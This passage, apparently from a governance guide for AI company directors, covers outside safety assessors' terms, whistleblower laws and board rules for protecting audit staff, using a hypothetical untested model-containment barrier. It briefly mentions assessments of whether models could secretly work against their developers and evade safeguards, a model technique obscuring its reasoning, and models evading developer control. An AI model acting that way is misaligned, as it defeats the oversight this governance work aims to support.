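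| Developer and assessor | What the assessor examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
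| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | As above, and no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
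| OpenAI, Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI redacts confidential information; the main readers are its own researchers |

As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessors checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a director most needs to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rigorous outside audits of AI developers that would cover internal deployment, information security and how a company makes safety decisions. Transluce may come closer to this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment that would cover how test results affect release decisions. Until then, an untested containment barrier at OpenAI could fall outside all four assessments, while METR would have a fair chance of finding one at Anthropic.

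Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. An engineer who knows that nobody tested the containment would probably hesitate to approach Apollo under that rule. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

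Apollo's terms contain one rule that directors can use. Apollo may not publish what it learned from employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A director who reads that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement about containment knows what to ask for next. Public objections by METR to Anthropic's redactions could help directors in the same way.

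The terms matter because outside reviews can also be delayed and softened. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. After OpenAI commented on the report, they edited its structure, emphasis and tone. Both organisations stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

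In an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. A director who reads such a note can ask to see the version from before the review.

Anthropic's arrangement is particularly vulnerable to legal labelling because METR has no access to privileged information. If lawyers at a developer with the same terms commissioned the containment audit, the assessor might never see it, though the directors of a Delaware company normally could. The assessor therefore can't check the executives on anything marked as privileged, and the directors have to examine that material themselves.

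Anthropic's trustees and directors, and OpenAI's safety committee, can read whatever the assessors publish, but they should have access to the full reports. Developers justify redactions by the need to keep secrets from competitors and attackers, which is no reason to hide the same passages from the people who govern the company. The Accord also calls for the board committee to receive reports from external auditors, which supports a request for the full text. A committee could require each assessor to send it the unredacted report on the day executives get theirs, along with a list of every evidence request the company refused.

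The committee should also ask which internal documents the outside assessor received. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw five passages that the public version left out and a draft of an internal review of the same report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A director can compare a list of the documents the assessor received with the audit register and the committee's own files. If the assessor has read an internal review that the committee has never heard of, the committee should get a copy that day and find out why it wasn't on the register.

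## Legal protection for audit staff who raise concerns

The register and the cross-checks work only if audit staff record what they find and tell directors, but an executive who dislikes a finding may be able to fire them. The law protects staff fairly well when they report fraud or another breach of law, but much less when they report that nobody tested a safeguard, which can be dangerous without being illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a 2024 open letter.

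An auditor with such a finding should therefore check whether it also reveals a breach of law or a false public statement. She should also check whom she may tell, because most of these laws protect reports only to certain people. The table summarises the main laws and, except for SB 53 and the federal bill, describes them as they stood at the end of 2025, including changes then due in 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | Which concerns | Reported to whom | Remedy | Deadline |
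|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Fraud and breaches of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors, or people at the company who can investigate | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, legal costs | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who reported to the SEC before the retaliation | Breaches of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs | Six years, or three from learning the facts; never more than ten |
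| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues who can investigate | Damages, court orders, legal costs | None stated; probably three years |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | Breaches of any law | Public authorities, managers, or colleagues who can investigate | Reinstatement, damages, legal costs, penalty of up to $10,000 | Usually three years to sue |
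| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and directors | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The company or authorities; the public in some cases | Set by each country | Set by each country |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety, cover-ups | The employer or a regulator; others under stricter conditions | Compensation without a cap | Three months, due to become six |
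| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, serious dangers, security weaknesses | Regulators, Congress, or people at the company who can investigate | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses | Six years, or three from learning the facts, whichever is later; never more than ten |

### Sarbanes-Oxley and Murray v. UBS

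Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits listed companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on defrauding shareholders. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, the section also covers subsidiaries in the company's consolidated accounts and the company's contractors. OSHA, a Labor Department agency, handles the complaints.

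An auditor who reports that a company hasn't tested its containment has a much stronger claim to legal protection if the company told investors that it tests containment before using a model. Failing to test is not fraud in itself, but that statement may have misled investors. The auditor doesn't have to prove fraud, and her belief only has to be reasonable for someone with her training and experience.

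An internal auditor who reports problems can count as a whistleblower even though reporting them is part of her job. The Labor Department's review board took this position in Robinson v. Morgan Stanley (2010), a case brought by an internal auditor.

An auditor who is fired after raising a concern usually has difficulty proving why the company fired her. The Supreme Court made this easier in Murray v. UBS Securities (2024). UBS had fired Trevor Murray, a mortgage securities researcher, after he told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that they must find an intent to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not have to prove that intent. He had to show that his complaint contributed to his dismissal, and UBS then had to prove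 by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

An auditor therefore doesn't need a written admission of retaliation from the chief executive. A good performance review, followed by a critical audit report and a dismissal a month later, is useful evidence. Still, Murray's case is not very encouraging. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS fired him, the appeals court again threw out the verdict in his favor, this time because the trial judge had defined "contributing factor" too broadly.

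An employee has 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to complain to OSHA, a deadline she could easily miss if she spends most of that time negotiating her departure. If the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can go to federal court, according to OSHA's *District court jurisdiction of retaliation complaints*. The company cannot use a clause in her contract to force her into private arbitration.

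### Dodd-Frank and the 120-day rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and a much longer deadline for filing a claim. It also covers securities fraud at private companies, so it could help an auditor at OpenAI who learns that the company has deceived its investors. But in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act protects only people who reported to the SEC before the company retaliated.

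An auditor who goes to her board first, as her profession expects, has no Dodd-Frank protection yet. According to Willkie (2019), Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, reported possible breaches of the US foreign bribery law to the board's audit committee, and the company fired him in June 2013. A jury awarded him about $11 million. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Most of Jury Verdict* explains that he lost $2.96 million of this on appeal, the extra back pay under Dodd-Frank, because the act does not cover purely internal complaints. The appeals court also set aside the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because of an error in the jury instructions. Wadler kept about $8 million because the dismissal also violated California public policy, which supports a separate claim in the state's courts.

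The SEC also pays rewards. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Internal auditors normally can't get a reward for what they learn at work, and neither can the staff of outside firms hired to do internal audits. There are three exceptions:

- The auditor reasonably believes that the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors.
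- She reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since she gave the information to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or her supervisor. If they already knew when she learned of it, the 120 days run from that day.

The SEC first used the 120-day exception in 2014, when it paid more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties whose company had not acted on an internal report.

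In the containment case, the head of internal audit gave her draft to the chief executive, her administrative supervisor, on 5 October 2027. If the finding also showed that the company had misled investors, she could qualify for a reward by reporting to the SEC on or after 2 February 2028, 104 days after the planned release. But the 120-day rule restricts only rewards, so she may report to the SEC on the first day. If she waits for the reward, Dodd-Frank does not protect her in the meantime. A confidentiality agreement cannot stop her from reporting either, because an SEC rule forbids companies from using one to block reports to the agency.

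### SB 53's protection for covered employees

California's SB 53 comes closest to protecting someone who reports an untested safeguard. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting its activities if the employee has reasonable cause to believe they pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if the developer has broken no law.

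*Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, sets a very high threshold for a catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

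Untested containment fits the last of these. The number of victims is harder to establish, because an auditor who knows that nobody tested a barrier does not know whether it would fail or how much harm would follow. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, argues that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. It notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short of the threshold, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

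A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety auditor very probably qualifies, because she assesses the controls against those incidents. An expense auditor who happens to see the containment file probably doesn't. A company could argue that even a safety auditor assesses the controls and not the risk itself. LawAI expects that courts may have to decide how far the definition extends. The board can largely remove the doubt by stating in the audit charter that safety auditors are responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents.

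Contractors and outside assessors do not qualify for the whistleblower protections. A California Assembly analysis lists removing contractors from these protections among the changes to the bill. A contractor who works full-time for one developer for years might persuade a court that she is its employee, but an outside assessor's employee could hardly argue the same.

Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. A covered employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Outside directors are not employees, so an auditor who tells one has to show that the director has authority over her. This is easy to show if the committee sets her pay and alone can dismiss her. If the chief executive controls both, the company can argue that she told the wrong person.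 A functional reporting line to the committee therefore strengthens her legal protection as well as her independence.

### The anonymous channel

Covered employees at large developers can also use the anonymous internal channel, whose reports go to officers and directors every quarter. The company must give the person who made a report a monthly update on its investigation. It does not have to share the report with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. In the containment case, an auditor who accused the chief executive of holding back the draft could expect the company to share the report with the other directors but not with the chief executive.

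The channel has several weaknesses. Quarterly sharing is too slow when the concern is a three-week delay. SB 53 does not specify who runs the channel, so the company could assign it to its lawyers or to an executive whom employees might want to accuse. It also does not forbid the company from working out who sent a report, which is easy if only four people have read the draft. LawAI also points out that anyone with a good-faith belief can use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, be fired, and have no claim under SB 53.

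If she has a claim, the burden of proof is the same as in Murray's case. She can also ask for a temporary order to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. The state penalty of up to $10,000 is trivial for a large developer, so the main deterrent is damages and legal costs.

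### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers every employee in the state, including an expenses auditor. It protects reports of a suspected breach of any federal, state or local law, even if reporting is part of the employee's job. SB 53 has no such wording about job duties, so auditors should rely on both laws where they can. If a company punishes an employee within 90 days of a report protected by section 1102.5, the court presumes retaliation unless the company rebuts that presumption.

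Section 1102.5 does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no law. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If the framework commits the developer to containment tests, an auditor who reports a missing test is reporting a breach of law and does not have to predict how many people might die. She should therefore check what the framework requires before she writes to anyone.

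Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would replace state safety laws for the most powerful models with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although according to a November summary from one of its sponsors, more protective state laws would stand. If California lost the power to enforce frameworks, an auditor who reported that a promised test was missing might no longer be reporting a breach of state law.

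### Erhart v. BofI

Charles Matthew Erhart's case illustrates how these laws work for an internal auditor. Erhart worked at BofI Federal Bank (now Axos Bank) in San Diego. He reported conduct he believed was wrongful to his supervisors and the government, and took copies of bank documents. After he lost his job, he sued the bank in 2015, and the bank sued him too.

The documents were Erhart's greatest legal risk. On 14 February 2017, a federal judge in *Erhart v BofI* rejected part of the bank's attempt to remove his whistleblower defences. The court ruled that his confidentiality agreement did not apply to communications with the government, and that an employee may be able to take documents to the extent necessary to support the allegations, according to Proskauer's *California Federal Court Permits Former Bank Internal Auditor's Whistleblower Claims to Proceed*.

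Audit staff who take the one report that proves an allegation are much easier to defend than those who copy a whole drive. An auditor at an AI developer has more to lose than one at a bank, because her files may describe how to attack a model's safeguards. A federal trade secrets law gives her some extra protection if she discloses trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected breach of law.

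In 2022, a jury found that Axos Bank, formerly BofI, had retaliated against an auditor. The bank maintained that it had fired him because he never returned from medical leave, according to Courthouse News' *Whistleblower fired for job abandonment, Axos Bank tells Ninth Circuit*. Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025) reports that the jury awarded him $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation, and that the appeals court upheld both awards in February 2025. The court relied partly on evidence that the bank had treated him differently from other workers, according to Hoff (2025), in *9th Circ. Backs Ex-Bank Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Suit Win*.

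The bank had also argued that Erhart had no reasonable belief that it broke securities law. The trial judge refused to hold him to a lawyer's standard and considered what a fairly junior auditor could believe, according to Mondaq's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict*. A head of internal audit with 20 years' experience should expect a stricter test. The judge awarded Erhart $2.4 million in legal fees, more than the $1.5 million verdict, so few auditors could afford such a case unless the law made the company pay.

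The bank's chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, separately sued Erhart for invading his privacy during Erhart's investigation, and won. A California appeals court later overturned that verdict because the jury instructions were misleading and ordered a new trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofI CEO's Trial Win Against Whistleblower Tossed on Appeal*. Erhart won the main case, but it took almost ten years.

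### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law protects more people and, in some respects, more kinds of concern. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, self-employed contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders and non-executive directors. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Breaches include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without plainly violating its wording, which helps someone who reports an untested safeguard.

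An auditor may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025. She may go public if reporting did not lead to proper action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. National law sets the amount of compensation and the deadline for claiming it.

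The United Kingdom is outside the directive. Its Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting this is in the public interest. The Act sets no minimum number of victims, and it covers employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. But an employee who claims unfair dismissal wins only if the tribunal finds that the report was the main reason for it, a harder test than Murray's. She normally has three months to begin a claim, but only seven days if she wants an interim order that keeps her pay going until the hearing. A 2025 law extends the three months to six, so she should check whether ministers have brought that change into force.

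### The federal AI whistleblower bill

No federal law in the United States specifically protects people who report dangers at AI developers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would do so. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in Congress on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labor committee. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

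The bill would cover independent contractors as well as employees, and would stop developers from enforcing confidentiality agreements against protected reports. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want several changes. The bill would not cover breaches of state AI laws or people who work for outside evaluators, and it does not mention unvested shares, which can make up much of a senior employee's pay.

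The objection from Gitau and colleagues that matters most to auditors concerns dangers that break no law. The bill would protect a report of a substantial and specific danger only if the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. In the containment case, the chief executive has ordered the missing test and would call that an appropriate response. An auditor who told the directors anyway might have to prove both that the danger was serious and that the response was inadequate. Gitau and colleagues know of no similar condition in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to remove this one.

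### One finding and five people

Suppose five people each discover that nobody tested a developer's containment. No law was clearly broken. Each reports the problem and soon afterwards loses a job or a contract.

An auditor at a listed developer outside California is protected mainly by Sarbanes-Oxley, though the law may not cover her particular finding. Suppose the company tells investors in its annual report that it tests containment before using each model, and she reports to the audit committee that this statement appears to be false. If the company retaliates, she has a reasonable claim and 180 days to file it. If the company never made such a statement, she probably has no federal claim, even if she uses the word "fraud" in her report. Her state's law may help, especially in New York.

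Sarbanes-Oxley probably does not apply to an auditor at a private Californian developer, but SB 53 does. Her best argument is that the developer promised in its framework to test the barrier, because section 1102.5 then protects her too. Without that promise, she has to show reasonable cause to believe in a danger above SB 53's threshold, and for this the evidence about the model matters more than the evidence about the barrier. Her case is fairly strong if evaluations show that the model can attack networks without human help and it now sits behind an untested barrier, but poor if the model is weak. She should put the evidence about the model in her report so that a court can later see she had it.

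Suppose a contractor in California tests safeguards for the same private developer and invoices it every month. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her unless she is legally an employee. California presumes that she is unless the company proves otherwise, so it may be worth asking a lawyer. If she is an independent contractor, the developer can decline to renew her contract, and she has only the rights in that contract. The federal bill would help her, but only if the company had not responded appropriately.

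**The employee in the EU**, who works in Dublin for a developer's Irish subsidiary, is much better protected than the other three. If the model has systemic risk under the AI Act, the developer must assess and reduce that risk, and he can reasonably argue that leaving the containment untested breached that duty. Irish law also protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered. It does not cover wrongdoing that it is the worker's job to detect unless the employer itself is responsible, so it should still protect an auditor. He normally has six months to complain and could receive up to five years' pay.

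An outside assessor whose nonprofit examines the developer's models under an unpaid agreement is not the developer's employee, so SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not stop the developer from ending her access. Sarbanes-Oxley would apply only if the developer were listed and she suspected fraud. The Supreme Court held in Lawson v. FMR (2014) that the act protects employees of a listed company's contractors, but that case concerned retaliation by the contractor, and an unpaid assessor may not count as a contractor. The EU directive is more useful where it applies, because it treats early cancellation of a contract for services as possible retaliation and can also protect her employer.

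The developer's own staff also take a risk if they bring the finding to the outside assessor. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor SB 53 lists an outside assessor as a recipient, so an engineer who tells her about the missing test may have no protection under either law. The danger is realistic. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been a contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. The engineer would be safer giving the same facts to the committee or the attorney general, if he is a covered employee and the committee has authority over him.

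## Practical protection for audit staff, and what to do when a report is blocked

Someone who takes a finding to the right person may still lose their job and wait years to win in court. Charles Erhart's case took almost ten years, and an AI developer would release about 33 models in that time at the usual pace of major releases. Winning would also leave the directors uninformed, because awarding an auditor damages does not get her report to them.

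A board can protect its auditors by adopting rules before anyone is in trouble. The most valuable rule is that nobody may dismiss the head of internal audit, or cut her pay, without the committee's consent, because the real reason for a dismissal is hard to prove afterwards. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. If OpenAI had needed a committee's consent, some directors would have had to look at the evidence while she still worked there.

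### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future models that are smarter than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or key research secrets. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. He said this made OpenAI's leaders unhappy and human resources gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and, by his account, told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

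OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for a leak. He had sent a brainstorming document to three outside researchers, and he called it harmless, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had removed the confidential parts first and that OpenAI objected only to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028. In July 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security and said OpenAI had told its board about the incident before he joined.

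The written warning would settle part of this dispute, but it is not public. Other staff support his view that security was a real problem. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who said employees had raised such concerns with OpenAI's leaders and directors since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security. The five people's accounts make the memo more credible, but they are not evidence of why OpenAI dismissed its author.

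### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made its reasoning harder to see. OpenAI began looking for a leak and suspected the three of passing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their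 Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and never in writing. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the outside assessor investigating the attack. He was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni says, and Koch also reports, that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and he took out the company's secrets. OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked for the access to be removed nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. All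 three, and Greenblatt, deny leaking anything.

In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express reprinted, OpenAI described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. It had no objection to Wang's email access in itself.

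In their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also mentioned rumours about a shared "board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or which rules they broke. It is not publicly known whether the committee reviewed the dismissals or answered the letter, or whether Balesni's talks with a board member about his proposal played any part. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), but no public reply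 is known.

No account describes Aschenbrenner or any of these three as an internal auditor, and neither dispute was about an audit report. An auditor backed by a charter and a committee might fare better. But in both cases OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of information, not contact with directors. A safety auditor handles sensitive information every day, so an executive who wants to get rid of her can probably find a document she shared and accuse her of mishandling it. A rule that covers only her contact with directors would not protect her from that accusation.

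### Rules to adopt before a dispute

**Consent before dismissal.** The model clause on appointing the head of internal audit lets only the committee dismiss her, but an executive could still suspend her, cut her team or move her to another job. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. An auditor in that position could not send her report, even if the committee reversed the decision a month later. The junior auditors who did the fieldwork need protection too.

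> Nobody may dismiss, suspend, demote or transfer the head of internal audit, or reduce the head's pay, shares, staff or access, without the Committee's prior written consent. The same applies to any auditor for 12 months after working on a critical finding. Before deciding whether to consent, the Committee must read the evidence and hear from the auditor without executives present. In an emergency, the company may suspend an auditor's access, but must tell the Committee's chair the same day and preserve the auditor's files and messages.

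The company can still remove a bad auditor if the committee consents, which answers an objection executives may raise. If an auditor has leaked a model's design, the evidence should persuade three or four independent directors, and the company can then defend the dismissal much more easily. The clause would have helped OpenAI in October 2026 if its evidence was as strong as it says.

**Contact with directors.** Aschenbrenner's account is the best argument for a written rule that talking to a director is never misconduct. The rule has to cover documents as well as conversations, or the company could still punish staff for sending a director a document.

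> Staff may contact a director about the company's safety, controls or conduct without asking permission or telling their managers, and doing so is never misconduct. Giving a director a record that the director may lawfully inspect is not a leak. Restricted annexes go through the secure channel the Committee provides.

Someone who expects to be disciplined for something else might email a director to gain protection. The rule covers the email, but the company can still discipline them for the earlier conduct.

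**Exit interviews.** A committee member should interview every departing safety auditor alone within a week of the company learning that the auditor will leave. Resignations matter as much as dismissals, because an auditor whose finding led to no action may simply take another job. The committee member should ask which audits are unfinished, whether anyone asked for a finding to be changed or delayed, and what the auditor would have examined next. The three researchers' letter appeared a week after their dismissal, so with this rule directors could have heard their account before the public did.

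**Independent counsel.** The company's lawyers act for the company, so they cannot advise an auditor who is in dispute with it. The committee can agree in advance to pay for a fixed number of hours with an outside lawyer of the auditor's choice. The bills should show only the hours, so that executives don't learn what the auditor asked. If the general counsel has recommended dismissing the auditor, the committee also needs its own lawyer.

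**Severance without gag clauses.** When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Others complained to the SEC that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive, and Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that such agreements might be stopping staff from going to regulators. In June 2024, current and former staff asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms for risk-related concerns and to create an anonymous route to the board, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

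An auditor's severance agreement can protect trade secrets, but it should pay a sum fixed in advance, let her keep her vested shares, and allow her to speak to directors, regulators and her own lawyer. A confidentiality exception that covers only government agencies is not enough, because a former auditor may be the only person who can tell the committee what a missing report contained.

### Speaking-up policies at four developers

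Developers also have general policies for staff who raise concerns. These are a poor substitute for an auditor's direct reporting line to the committee, but the auditor may need them if that line fails. They may also be the only option for engineers who know that a control hasn't been tested.

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, rated OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer. Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it applied only to its employees.

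The table describes OpenAI's policy of January 2026 and the other companies' rules at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Can staff reach directors directly? | Who investigates | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The policy names no direct line; Compliance may pass concerns on | Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security for misconduct; Compliance and subject experts review safety concerns | A manager, for misconduct; the person who reported it hears the outcome as far as confidentiality allows; directors only if staff escalate it |
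| Anthropic | Only with complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer receives reports; the Responsible Scaling Policy named no separate investigator | The officer updated the board on substantial breaches |
| Google | The audit committee must have a channel for accounting and auditing complaints; no published route for AI safety | Not published for AI safety | Not published for AI safety |
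| Meta | As at Google | Not published for AI safety | Not published for AI safety |

OpenAI's (2026) published policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct, which includes breaches of law or company policy, can lead to an investigation. For a safety concern, the Compliance team only checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then tell senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't have to.

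In the containment case, Compliance could decide that the chief executive is the right person and close the matter. The auditor should therefore report the missing test as a safety concern, and report the order to hold back her audit report as misconduct, citing the charter clause that the order breaks. Even then, OpenAI's target of an update within 30 days is longer than the three weeks the chief executive wants.

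The policy also lists Global Security Investigations as one of the teams staff can report misconduct to. That team questioned the three researchers about the suspected leak, according to Hindustan Times. An employee who fears a similar accusation would be unlikely to report misconduct to it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* now makes a weaker commitment to inform directors. The 2024 version described a process for taking certain concerns directly to the board's audit committee. Under the 2026 version, OpenAI "may" notify that committee if the allegations are serious enough. The 2024 version also banned staff from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. The main text of the 2026 version does not repeat this ban, though OpenAI states that it cannot use the reporting system's metadata to identify people.

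AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI still found no appeal process, no direct route to the safety committee and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, though it acknowledged that OpenAI might have these in practice. The separate procedure matters most to an auditor whose chief executive is blocking her report. A board could create one by putting the committee chair's contact details in the policy and sending the chair every complaint about an executive on the day it arrives.

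### Steps for an auditor whose report is blocked

Suppose that on Tuesday 5 October 2027 the chief executive in the containment case stops asking and orders the head of internal audit to send nothing to the directors before 26 October. The release is due on 21 October. The head of internal audit can take the following steps in order, but the main American whistleblower laws do not require her to finish the internal steps before taking the external ones. If people are in immediate danger, she should call a lawyer and a regulator the same day.

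1. **Record the obstruction, on 5 October.** She should write down who gave the order, when, in what words and which report it covers, and add this to the audit file and the register. She should avoid guesses about motive, which a lawyer can later use to make her look hostile. She should not record the conversation secretly, because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent. Disappearing messages are also a mistake. Korbak calls them a basic security practice, but an auditor needs the record.

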